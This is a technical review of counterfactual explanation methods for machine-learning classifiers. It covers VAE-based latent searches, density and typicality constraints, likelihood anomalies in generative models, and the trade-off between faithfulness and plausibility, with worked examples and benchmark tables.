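Jiang and colleagues keep the existing classifier and train their clustered VAE, L-GMVAE, on its predictions. In their experiments on tabular data, they used five clusters for each predicted class. The ELBO contains two KL terms. One encourages the model to use all the clusters of a class equally, and the other keeps each record's code close to its cluster.

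The LAPACE search method follows a straight line from the applicant's latent code to the centre of each cluster in the desired class. The user can choose the first point that the classifier assigns to that class, the decoded centre, or something between them. Earlier points need smaller changes, while later ones tend to be more typical of the class. Straight lines are less risky here than in an ordinary VAE because training has gathered each class around known centres, although a line could still cross a region with little data.

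In tests with a random forest and a neural network on each of four datasets, the original classifier assigned every decoded centre to the intended class. On the two datasets for which Jiang and colleagues measured whole paths, the average local outlier factor stayed near 1 and often fell below 1 at the centres, so the centres lay in areas at least as dense as their surroundings. When they retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data, the decoded centres always kept the intended class.

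LAPACE can also follow rules about features. If a decoded point breaks a rule, LAPACE adjusts the point's code by gradient descent until the point complies or the corrections reach a set limit. With five randomly chosen rules per input, LAPACE always found a valid counterfactual on the wine and home-loan data. Two versions of FACE, the method that returns real records, did so for 74% to 100% of inputs. LAPACE's adjustment depends only on the rules, so it could move a code out of its cluster.

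LAPACE makes dense regions easy to reach but doesn't set a minimum density. The centre of a Gaussian is its most probable code, but it can still decode to a low-density point, because decoding can stretch the space there or the cluster may represent unusual applicants. The method treats all the clusters of a class alike and doesn't compare how common their centres are among real people. As with other latent searches, a separate density model could reject rare points afterwards.

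Using the decoded centres also makes the advice less personal. Everyone who wants the same decision receives the same five end points, so small changes to an applicant's record never alter them. The first approved point on each path is more personal, but it lies nearer the decision boundary and is less likely to remain valid after the classifier is retrained. The guarantee of validity also depends on successful training, so Jiang and colleagues recommend checking every decoded centre with the classifier before using the method. An organisation that replaces its classifier would have to repeat that check and probably retrain the VAE on the new predictions.

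## Does every point the decoder can produce lie where data are dense?

An ordinary decoder can produce inputs from sparse regions, which is largely why some methods redesign the latent space. The REVISE and CLUE papers say that the decoder keeps the search on the data manifold, which roughly assumes that it produces only inputs from dense regions. Whether that assumption holds depends largely on how far apart the classes are.

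### Two clusters with a gap between them

Suppose that each input is a single number. Half of all inputs come from a Gaussian cluster centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier approves every input above 0. The density is

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x\,|\,{-2},\,0.25)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x\,|\,2,\,0.25),$$

which is 0.399 at either centre but only 0.00027 at the decision boundary, four standard deviations from both. The ratio is $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. Only about one real input in 15,000 lies anywhere this sparse. Yet a search that starts in the left cluster and stops as soon as the decision changes will return a point just above 0. A test of closeness to the manifold wouldn't help, because the manifold here is the whole line.

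The latent code of this point gives no warning either. Let the prior $p(z)$ be a standard Gaussian, and let the decoder $g$ be noiseless and increasing. As in a normalizing flow, the density of an input is then the density of its code divided by how much the decoder stretches the space there:

$$p(x)=\frac{p(z)}{|g'(z)|},\qquad x=g(z).$$

To reproduce the data exactly, $g$ must map each percentile of the codes to the same percentile of the inputs. The most probable code, $z=0$, is also the median, so it decodes to the median input, $x=0$, which is the sparsest point between the clusters. The centre of the right cluster is the 75th percentile of the inputs, so its code is 0.67, where the prior density is about 20% lower than at $z=0$.

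The slope of the decoder makes up the difference. At the centre of a cluster it is about 0.8, but at the boundary it must be

$$g'(0)=\frac{p(z=0)}{p(x=0)}=\frac{0.399}{0.00027}\approx1{,}490.$$

All inputs between −1 and 1 must come from codes between −0.029 and 0.029. A smooth network is unlikely to learn such a steep function. If the slope never exceeds 10 and $g(0)=0$, every code between −0.05 and 0.05 decodes to an input between −0.5 and 0.5. At least 4% of the decoder's outputs then fall in an interval that contains 0.13% of the real data.

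More latent dimensions don't remove the difficulty. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that any function that turns standard Gaussian codes into two equal Gaussian clusters must somewhere have a slope of at least

$$\sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert m_2-m_1\rVert^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the centres and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For the example this gives $0.5e^8$, again about 1,490. Adding Gaussian noise to the decoder's output barely changes the requirement, because the noise acts like extra latent coordinates with a small slope.

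They also trained VAEs on 50,000 samples from two clusters with a standard deviation of 1. When the centres were at −10 and 10, the bound was above $10^{21}$, and the VAE produced many points between the clusters. Adding layers increased the decoder's largest slope only linearly, and further training increased it only logarithmically. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) finds the same limit in models that generate robots' actions, where the number of separate clusters a model can cover grows with the model's steepness relative to the distance between clusters.

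A decoder that is too smooth makes the search more likely to stop in the gap. Suppose the code moves in steps of 0.1. With the exact decoder, the first approved point would lie between 0 and 0.5 only about 2% of the time, because the range of codes for that interval is so narrow that the search usually jumps over it. With a decoder whose slope is at most 10, the first approved point would lie there at least half the time. With small enough steps, the search would stop in the gap with either decoder.

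The bound grows exponentially with the squared distance between the clusters, so it causes no problem when they are close. With centres at −1 and 1, a decoder slope of only 3.7 is enough, and the density at the boundary is 27% of the density at a centre.

### Three failures with an accurate VAE

Downs and colleagues built three examples with data generated from the VAE's own formulas, so the VAE matches the data distribution exactly. REVISE failed in all three, and poor decoder training can't be the reason.

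REVISE can stop at a point where the density is low. In an example from Downs and colleagues, the data form two clusters near −2 and 2, the boundary is at 0, and REVISE stops just past it. They call the result "extremely unlikely", but their formulas give a milder case than the one above. The decoder's slope at the boundary is about 13, and about 7% of codes decode to points between −1 and 1, so a small share of the data lies between the clusters. The density at the boundary is about 8% of the density at a cluster's centre. Downs and colleagues expect the problem whenever the two classes are easy to separate.

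REVISE can also fail because of the shape of the classifier's boundary. Suppose there are again two clusters, but approval also depends on a second feature. In the left cluster, the classifier approves only people whose second feature is above 1, which is about 1.5% of them. In the right cluster, it approves everyone above −1, which is more than 98%. REVISE moves someone in the left cluster up to the nearby boundary, where the density is about 9% of the cluster's peak, instead of across to the right cluster, where most people are approved. This failure doesn't require a gap between the clusters, because every cluster has sparse outskirts where a classifier's boundary can lie.

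The remaining failure is that the search can end without reaching a valid counterfactual. The data lie along a C-shaped arc from 18 degrees anticlockwise to 342 degrees, and the classifier approves points in the upper right quarter. Someone near the lower tip is close to the approved region in a straight line, but the arc ends before reaching it. The gradient pushes the code towards the tip, where the probability of approval is only about 0.17, and the search stays there. To succeed, it would first have to move away from the approved region and go round the whole arc. If we ignore the distance term, the formulas imply that everyone between 225 and 342 degrees gets stuck, which is 36% of the population.

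This last problem comes from gradient search, not from the decoder's range, which includes all the approved people. C-CHVAE samples codes in every direction, so it could find them. Returning no answer is also arguably better than recommending a profile that almost no one has.

The examples prove that these failures are possible, but not that they are common. In the CARLA benchmark by Pawelczyk and colleagues, REVISE changed every decision on the Adult and Give Me Some Credit datasets. Its success rates were low in later tests by Markou and colleagues, and dead ends are one possible cause.

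### Requiring more confidence before stopping

In the two-cluster example, raising REVISE's target probability from 50% to 99% would still leave the endpoint where data are sparse. The best possible classifier has log-odds of $16x$, so the endpoint would move only from 0 to 0.29, where the density is 0.3% of the density at a cluster's centre. Reaching a tenth of the central density would take a target of about 99.99996%.

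The right target also depends on the classifier. With log-odds of $5x$, the slope that Downs and colleagues used, a target of 99% moves the endpoint to 0.92, where the density is about 10% of the peak. The data are the same in both cases, so a user who sets a confidence level doesn't know how dense the data will be at the endpoint. When classes overlap, a high target can push the search past the far side of the desired class.

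In *Clarity* (2024), Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues described the same difficulty in images. A classifier's output rises steeply in the sparse zone between two classes and is almost flat beyond it. Once the search reaches the flat region, the gradient is weak and noisy, so it does little to move the image further into its new class. Decoding doesn't help, because the latent space compresses the sparse zone into a narrow band, as the steep decoder did above. They argue that this makes REVISE converge slowly and often stop too early.

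Averaging several classifiers, with a target of 99%, improved REVISE only slightly on handwritten digits. Some counterfactuals were still unrealistic (an 8 turned into a 0) or ambiguous (a 0 turned into a 9), and one 3 did not become an 8. On photographs of celebrities, changing the hair colour sometimes also changed the person's apparent gender or added make-up.

Theobald and colleagues' own method, Clarity, trains the classifiers directly on the latent codes. The probability then changes more gradually between classes, and the decoder and a full image classifier no longer have to run at each step. They say that this makes Clarity about ten times as fast. Its digits also look better, though accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. But the evidence consists of a few pictures, with weights chosen by eye, and includes no measured densities or convergence curves. Clarity also can't explain an existing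 image classifier, because it needs a classifier that takes latent codes as input.

### Restricting the code to a plausible region

Another approach is to keep the search away from implausible codes. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) does this when explaining systems in which a neural network's predictions feed into an optimisation problem. In its main test, a network takes a map from the game Warcraft as input and predicts how difficult each area is to cross, and a solver finds the easiest path. The counterfactual is a similar map on which a different path would be best.

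They point out that the most probable code under a Gaussian prior is a very unusual one. In 64 dimensions, the length they used for the maps, the prior is highest at the origin, but nearly all codes lie at a distance of about 8 from it. CF-OPT therefore adds the penalty

$$\Omega(z)=\beta\bigl(\lVert z\rVert-C\bigr)^2,$$

where $C$ is the average distance of a code from the origin. The more familiar penalty $\beta\lVert z\rVert^2$, which rewards a high prior density, would pull the search towards the origin. In the two-cluster example, that is the middle of the gap.

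CF-OPT's penalty rules out some bad candidates. In 64 dimensions, the midpoint between two random codes is typically 5.7 from the origin, much closer than the 8.00 typical of a random code. But the penalty depends only on distance from the origin, so it can't detect a gap that lies in one direction. Suppose the first coordinate decides which cluster an input belongs to, and the gap is at $z_1=0$. Setting only that coordinate to 0 reduces the typical distance from 8.00 to 7.94, so the penalty barely changes.

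In 40 tests on the Warcraft maps, a VAE reconstructed the counterfactual maps with less error when the penalty was heavier. This is encouraging, but reconstruction error can also be low where data are rare. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also found that their penalty left the final loss almost unchanged, while the loss with $\beta\lVert z\rVert^2$ rose rapidly with $\beta$. But each loss includes its own penalty, and a typical code has $\lVert z\rVert^2\approx64$, so $\beta\lVert z\rVert^2$ adds about $64\beta$ to the loss even if the counterfactual is equally good.

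The slope of the decoder is a more direct warning sign. Salmona and colleagues mention earlier work that discards outputs where the generator's Jacobian is large. With the exact decoder in the example, discarding codes near 0 where the slope is above 10 would exclude points with a density below about a tenth of the peak. But this works only if the decoder has learned to be steep in the gap. If a smooth decoder filled the gap with false inputs, this test would not discard them.

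With a prior that has several clusters, as in C-CHVAE and L-GMVAE, the decoder doesn't need to be steep. If the codes formed clusters at −2 and 2, the decoder could copy them, and $p(z)$ would be as low in the gap as $p(x)$, so a threshold on $p(z)$ would exclude the gap. C-CHVAE has such a prior but doesn't apply a threshold on $p(z)$, and its range limits don't exclude the gap.

Any rule based on $p(z)$ also depends on how the latent space is arranged, since stretching the space changes $p(z)$ without changing the data. The metric in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* avoids this dependence, so two latent spaces that generate the same distribution of inputs give the same path. However, the method sets no minimum density for points on the path.

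### Sampling instead of searching

The third reply is to generate recourse directly instead of searching for it. Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, train a model called GenRe to do this. They pair each rejected person with real people who had the good outcome and whom the classifier approves with enough confidence. A pair's probability is proportional to $e^{-\lambda C}$, where $C$ is the total change to the features, so nearby people are more likely partners. A transformer learns to produce the second record of a pair from the first, one feature at a time. For a new applicant, GenRe draws ten records and returns the one with the highest classifier confidence.

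Such a model learns only from real approved people, so nothing in its training makes its outputs stop at the boundary. The distance weight can still pull them into sparse regions. In the two-cluster example with $\lambda = 5$, the ideal samples for someone at −2 would centre on 0.75, where the density is 4% of the peak. However, Garg and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the same $\lambda$ would move the centre only from 2 to about 1.8.

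They compared GenRe with earlier methods on three datasets. A counterfactual counts as an inlier if it passes a local-outlier test, and as valid if the random forest that supplied the labels assigns it the desired class. The methods had access only to a neural network trained on those labels.

| Method | Adult: inliers | Adult: valid | COMPAS: inliers | COMPAS: valid | HELOC: inliers | HELOC: valid |
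|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 76% | 51% | 23% | 59% | 97% | 35% |
| PROBE | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 7% | 69% |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 0% | 7% | 100% | 14% | 4% |
| CRUDS | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 57% | 100% |
| Nearest approved real person | 89% | 85% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| GenRe | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

GenRe did well throughout, but so did returning the nearest real person who had the good outcome and for whom the network predicted it with at least 70% confidence. Matching the real person also required smaller changes, for example 0.47 against 0.69 on Adult. Much of GenRe's success may therefore come from its choice of training pairs. Drawing the same kind of weighted sample from a diffusion model gave fewer inliers on Adult and COMPAS (79% and 81%), even though Salmona and colleagues had found that diffusion models represent separate clusters better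 than VAEs.

PROBE's results suggest that demanding more confidence can push counterfactuals into regions where data are sparse. PROBE searches for counterfactuals that remain valid after small changes, which takes them well past the decision boundary, but it has no model of the data. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were outliers, as were those from ROAR, a similar method. A latent search with a high confidence target should do better because the decoder constrains it, but these experiments don't test that.

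The CRUDS results come from CARLA's implementation, which uses gradient search instead of the sampling method that Downs and colleagues described. CRUDS's share of inliers varied widely with the weight on distance, while GenRe's stayed high. The results on real data do not include REVISE.

### Closeness to real neighbours

CARLA does include REVISE and CLUE. The table gives the average share of each counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours that the classifier approved.

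| Method | Adult: neural network | Adult: logistic regression | Credit: neural network | Credit: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 23% | 16% | 58% | 59% |
| DiCE | 71% | 58% | 90% | 88% |
| CEM, no autoencoder | 26% | 20% | 95% | 74% |
| CEM with a VAE penalty | 12% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| REVISE | 20% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| CLUE | 82% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| FACE (better version) | 65% | 64% | 99% | 98% |

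The perfect scores on Give Me Some Credit are weak evidence for the decoder, because 93% of the people in that dataset have the good outcome and a record chosen at random would probably score about as high. On Adult, only 24% have the good outcome, so REVISE's 20% with the neural network is no better than chance. Its counterfactuals got the desired decision while most of the people around them did not, as we would expect if the search stopped just across the decision boundary. FACE, which returns real records, had much steadier scores.

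The measure is also a poor substitute for density because it ignores how far away the neighbours are. In the two-cluster example, a counterfactual at 0.5 would usually have five approved neighbours and score 100%, although the density there is about 1% of the peak.

The latent paths of Jiang and colleagues are better evidence that the decoder produces points where data are dense. On HELOC and wine, the paths' average local outlier factor stayed near 1 even where they crossed the boundary, whereas a gap like the one in the example should have raised that average.

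The classifiers' accuracy, between 73% and 77% on these datasets, may explain why it didn't. If the best possible classifier can tell two equal Gaussian clusters apart only 75% of the time, their centres are 1.35 standard deviations apart, and their combined density has a single peak, at the decision boundary. A dip appears there only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an accuracy above 84%. Real records aren't Gaussian, and a better classifier might separate them more accurately, but on data like these the boundary may well pass through a dense region.

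Results from the Wachter search give some support to this explanation. The search has no model of the data and tends to stop near the boundary, yet 97% of its results on HELOC were inliers in tests by Garg and colleagues. On COMPAS the share was only 23%, even though the network's 70% accuracy suggests that the classes overlap there too. Four of the seven features in COMPAS are categorical, and a search that ignores the data can produce combinations of categories that nobody has, even when the classes overlap. A decoder might prevent such combinations.

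The high densities that Furman and colleagues measured for C-CHVAE also suggest that the decoder produces points where data are dense. But they measured density with normalizing flows, which are smooth functions of Gaussian codes and so can put false density between clusters, just as a VAE can. Using a separate flow for each predicted class avoids this problem between classes, but not within a class. Their benchmark also leaves out REVISE and CLUE, and its results for C-CHVAE are hard to reconcile with those of Garg and colleagues, who found 7% inliers on COMPAS and 14% on HELOC.

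### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test needs data with a known density and an adjustable gap between clusters. One could generate mixtures of clusters whose centres are one to eight standard deviations apart, in different numbers of dimensions, with and without categorical features. Němeček and colleagues came close to this with their tests on artificial data, but they didn't vary the separation of the classes and included only one latent search, C-CHVAE.

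One experiment would run REVISE, C-CHVAE and CLUE with two decoders each, one trained in the usual way and one built to reproduce the true distribution. Failures with only the trained decoder would be errors of learning, while failures with both would come from the search and its objective. The experiment would also run each method with a higher confidence target, with a restricted or clustered latent space, and with an explicit density threshold, and would run a sampler such as GenRe alongside them.

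The main result should be the share of counterfactuals that are rarer than 95% of real approved inputs, compared at equal validity and equal distance from the original, because averages could hide the few people who get absurd advice. If the decoder's range constrains the search enough, this share should stay near 5% however wide the gap becomes. If the share rises with the gap but a clustered latent space brings it back down, the main problem is how the codes are organised. If only the explicit threshold brings it down, the search needs an explicit density estimate.

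## Does a denser counterfactual make a better explanation?

Researchers who rely on the decoder, an exact density or a reorganised latent space all take for granted that a counterfactual improves as it moves to where data are denser. The usual reasoning is that people find common inputs more believable. For example, in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) require changes to look plausible to a human, which they interpret technically as staying within the data manifold and not producing an outlier. But a model's density and a person's idea of realism can differ greatly, at least for images.

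### Unfamiliar images with higher densities

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the model's densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. Glow assigned much higher densities to the house numbers, although its training set contained none.

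The team measured this in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher densities. The new photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number was about $10^{994}$ times as dense as a typical photograph of the kind Glow was trained on.

VAEs and an autoregressive model behaved the same way, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had even higher densities, at 0.59 bits. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the photographs.

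To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-density by a quadratic around the average image. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ an unfamiliar one with the same mean. Then

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\bigl\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\bigr\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the model's log-density. If the log-density falls away from the mean in every direction, data with less variance get a higher average. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs and 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. As the formula predicts, pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both sets.

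A counterfactual search starts from a real image and usually penalises distance, so it is unlikely to turn a photograph of a horse into a house number. A more realistic concern is that it will fade the image towards grey. If the image's 3,072 values followed a standard Gaussian distribution, reducing the contrast of a typical image by 1% would multiply its density by about $10^{13}$. With ten features, the same change would raise the density by only about 10%. A search that rewards density in image space could therefore improve its score mainly by fading the picture, and the user would learn nothing about the classifier from that change.

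### The densest input may never occur

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never lie near its centre, where the density is highest, because that region has too little volume. CF-OPT's penalty on latent codes allowed for this, but the same applies to whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, yet samples never resemble it. They suspect something similar happens in their flow model, which gave house numbers high densities but never generated them.

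They therefore propose testing whether an input's log-density is close to the average. For a single input, the test is

$$\bigl|-\log p(x')-\mathbb H\bigr|\le\epsilon,$$

where the entropy $\mathbb H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution. The team estimates $\mathbb H$ from the training data and sets $\epsilon$ by resampling held-out data. The test caught several of the unfamiliar datasets, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

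For counterfactuals, this test would set a maximum density as well as a minimum. The digits that Shao and Kersting produced with two gradient steps were about 5,000 times as dense as real digits. In terms of typicality, this is a warning sign, though they present it as a success. PPCEF is less prone to this problem because it rewards density only up to the training median.

Typicality is not the same as plausibility either. Suppose that applicants have ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one applicant in 5,800 lies within a distance of 1 from the point where all ten features are average, and the density at that point is about 150 times the density at a typical applicant. A loan officer would probably still find a perfectly average applicant believable. The test can also accept unrealistic images, because it measures only density. Adding noise to an image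 lowers its density and fading it raises the density, so doing both can leave the density unchanged.

### Density depends on how features are measured

Suppose that incomes have a median of £30,000 and that their logarithms follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a bank records income in pounds, the density at £15,000 is 1.2 times that at £30,000. If it records the logarithm of income, the density at £30,000 is 1.6 times that at £15,000. A density threshold could therefore reject only the £30,000 income on the first scale and only the £15,000 income on the second, although the applicants are the same.

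Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this problem remains even when the density model has no errors. If the bank records income as a percentile, every income has the same density, so a threshold accepts either everyone or no one. With several features, converting each to its percentile among people who share the values of the earlier features has the same result. The typicality test then accepts every input. Le Lan and Dinh also construct scales that reverse the original ranking of densities.

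They conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies makes strong assumptions about the choice of features and should state them. A bank could do this by choosing scales on which equal differences seem equally important. Categorical features are less of a problem because renaming the categories leaves their probabilities unchanged, although splitting "employed" into twenty occupations makes each occupation less probable than "employed" was.

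A ratio of two densities for the same input also avoids the problem, since changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor. For example, $p(x'|y')/p(x')$ compares how common a counterfactual is in its new class with how common it is overall. But a very rare input can have a high ratio, so the ratio would not replace the density constraint.

### Images remain difficult, tables less so

Shao and Kersting write that their kind of sum-product network is "not fooled" by certain unfamiliar-image tests that VAEs, flows and autoregressive models consistently fail. The following year, Ventola, Braun and colleagues, including Kersting, reported a less favourable result in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023). They trained a probabilistic circuit, the family to which sum-product networks belong, to classify house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of house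 numbers, it rejected only 24% of images in LSUN, an unfamiliar dataset.

These findings don't strictly conflict, because Ventola and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the circuit's class predictions, not its density. However, Shao and Kersting used one network both to classify and to estimate density, so a good density would not have prevented overconfident classification. Ventola and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by estimating the uncertainty in the circuit's weights, which made the circuit 2.7 times as precise at detecting LSUN images.

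More recent work suggests that the overall density discards useful information. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the likelihood at many nodes inside a probabilistic circuit, each covering some of the features. They compare the average values for a batch of inputs with the values expected under the circuit's own distribution. This detected unfamiliar batches better than the overall likelihood did, and it showed which features had shifted. The method could be used to check a whole set of counterfactuals against the population, but so far it works only for discrete features, and it doesn't evaluate counterfactuals one at a time.

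Flows trained on images still have the original problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again found that Glow, trained on either CIFAR-10 or photographs of celebrities, gave house numbers higher densities than familiar images. The effect was strongest when the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order by perturbing an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This requires a similarity measure from outside the density model.

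Results on tabular data are more encouraging. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. On average, a random normal record had a higher density than a random anomaly 86% of the time, the best result among 14 methods. In an earlier study with Glow, a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a higher density than a random house-number image only 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the tables' lower dimension (most have fewer than 100 features) and to their features being less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels.

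The definition of failure is lenient. A flow fails only if most of the other methods outperform it and every one that does so leads by more than a set margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow ranked anomalies above normal records more than half the time and still passed, partly because one method outperformed it by only 0.0002. The 86% average doesn't depend on this definition, so it is better evidence. But the anomalies in that average were fixed in advance, whereas a counterfactual search may actively find inputs whose density the model overestimates.

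None of these tests measured what people find plausible. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) define plausibility by density in *CountARFactuals*, but note that plausibility as users perceive it is a different concept. The human evidence from CEM and CLUE is indirect. Experts accepted nearly all of CEM's explanations for invoices, although those explanations were produced without the constraint of a data model, and CLUE's survey tested whether people could predict a network's uncertainty. A direct test would be to show people counterfactuals that differ in density but are equally far from the original input, and ask which could be real.

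### Realism that the classifier never learned

A plausible counterfactual can still mislead people about the classifier. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show this with a simple network that classifies handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy. They used several methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The Wachter search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, while REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network classified both as 7s with high confidence.

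REVISE's image looks realistic because of its VAE, which was trained on digits separately from the classifier. The other image shows that the classifier also accepts a barely altered 9 as a 7. Someone who saw only REVISE's image might instead conclude that the classifier recognises a 7 much as a person does.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two aims. A plausible counterfactual comes from the real distribution of the desired class, $p(x|y')$. A faithful one comes from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned, $p_\theta(x|y')$, where $\theta$ is now the classifier's weights. They derive this distribution from the classifier's score for the class, $s_{y'}(x)$, before its conversion to a probability:

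$$p_\theta(x|y')\propto e^{s_{y'}(x)}=e^{-E_\theta(x|y')}.$$

The negative score $E_\theta$ is called the energy, so low energy corresponds to high density under the classifier. Their method, ECCCo, needs no separate generative model and minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+\lambda_1d(x,x')+\lambda_2E_\theta(x'|y')+\lambda_3\Omega(x').$$

The last term penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction. This technique measures how badly the classifier's score fits the true label on each held-out example. For a new input, it returns the set of labels whose fit is no worse than a chosen quantile of those measurements. For an ambiguous digit, the set might contain both 7 and 9. $\Omega$ is a smooth measure of how far the set's size exceeds a chosen allowance, so the search favours inputs with few credible labels.

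Energy contains information that the predicted probabilities do not. If the scores for two classes are 5 and 1, the first class has a probability of 98%. Scores of 15 and 11 give the same probability, but the energy is −15 instead of −5. Ordinary training affects only the differences between scores, so it doesn't determine their common level. Two classifiers could make identical predictions for every input and still have different energies, so ECCCo might give different "faithful" explanations for the same behaviour.

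A joint energy model largely removes this ambiguity. Its training lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the model, so its scores have to describe the data as well as separate the classes. An ordinary classifier's scores can keep rising far from any data. This may be why Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots without proper regularisation.

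### ECCCo compared with REVISE

To measure faithfulness, the team generates samples from the classifier by starting with random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy, with some added noise. They then average the counterfactual's distance from these samples. To measure plausibility, they average its distance from real examples of the desired class. Lower values are better for both.

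The results below are for a dataset of Californian housing. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches over the principal components of the features, using as many components as REVISE's VAE has latent dimensions.

| Classifier | Method | Distance from classifier's samples | Distance from real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
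| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With ordinary networks, faithfulness and plausibility conflicted on both the housing data and Give Me Some Credit. ECCCo was the most faithful method, but its counterfactuals were even further from real examples than those of the Wachter search. With the joint energy models, which had learned the housing data better, REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful on that data, and ECCCo+ was almost as plausible as REVISE.

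On handwritten digits, the differences in faithfulness were tiny. With the simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243, REVISE 0.248 and the Wachter search 0.247. Plausibility differed more, with ECCCo scoring 0.420 and REVISE 0.301.

ECCCo has an advantage on the faithfulness measure because it minimises energy, and counterfactuals closer to low-energy samples score better. The plausibility measure has a different flaw, which is that a low average distance from real examples doesn't guarantee high density. Suppose the desired class consists of two clusters at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average distance is 2.2 at the centre of either cluster but 2.0 in the empty gap at 0, so a point in the gap gets the better score.

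### Advice for a person or an audit of a model

The right balance depends on what the explanation is for. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) distinguishes explanations that help someone understand a model's decision boundary from those that recommend what a person should do.

For an audit, faithfulness matters more. If a bank's classifier approves a nonsensical application, the auditor needs to know, but a search restricted to dense regions would never find that application. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should look plausible only if the model has learned something plausible. On this view, an implausible result is evidence of a fault. Realistic counterfactuals can reveal other faults, such as the link between hair colour and gender that REVISE exposed. Those faults may affect more people because they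 occur among ordinary inputs. An auditor could run the search with and without the density constraint and compare the results.

An applicant gains little from learning that the classifier would approve a record no one could have. The suggested record must still win approval, but whether it reflects what the classifier has learned about good borrowers matters less. Requiring density therefore makes more sense when advising applicants than when auditing the classifier.

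High density isn't sufficient for advice, however. Dandl and colleagues warn that plausible counterfactuals are not recommendations for action, because they don't show which interventions would bring about the new values. Identifying those interventions requires knowledge of causes. An applicant may also change the features that the classifier uses without becoming any more likely to repay. Dandl and colleagues also question whether counterfactuals should always stay near the data, since some changes of class may require extrapolation.

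### What a supported counterfactual costs

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the nearest input that receives the desired decision with the nearest such input that also has "data support", meaning $p(x')>0$. This is much weaker than requiring $p(x')>\gamma$. A VAE with a Gaussian decoder has positive density everywhere, so requiring $p(x')>0$ would exclude nothing.

They also state that if the generative model is perfect, requiring data support at most doubles the counterfactual's distance from the input. A bound like this follows from moving the nearest counterfactual to the closest point on the data manifold. The input is itself on the manifold, so this move is no longer than the distance from the input to the nearest counterfactual. But the new point may no longer get the desired decision.

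Requiring a counterfactual to lie near real data can put it much farther from the original input. Suppose all real applicants have a second feature of 0, and a classifier approves anyone whose first feature is above 50 or whose second is above 1. For someone at $(0,0)$, the nearest counterfactual is about 1 away, but no real applicants are there. The nearest counterfactual with data support is about 50 away.

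Pawelczyk and colleagues used C-CHVAE to find the supported counterfactuals, and its percentile shifts again tended to be larger than those of Growing Spheres and the integer program. The extra changes made the counterfactuals more like correctly approved borrowers, who mostly pay on time. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals had similar numbers of late payments to these borrowers, whereas the integer program often left some late payments unchanged.

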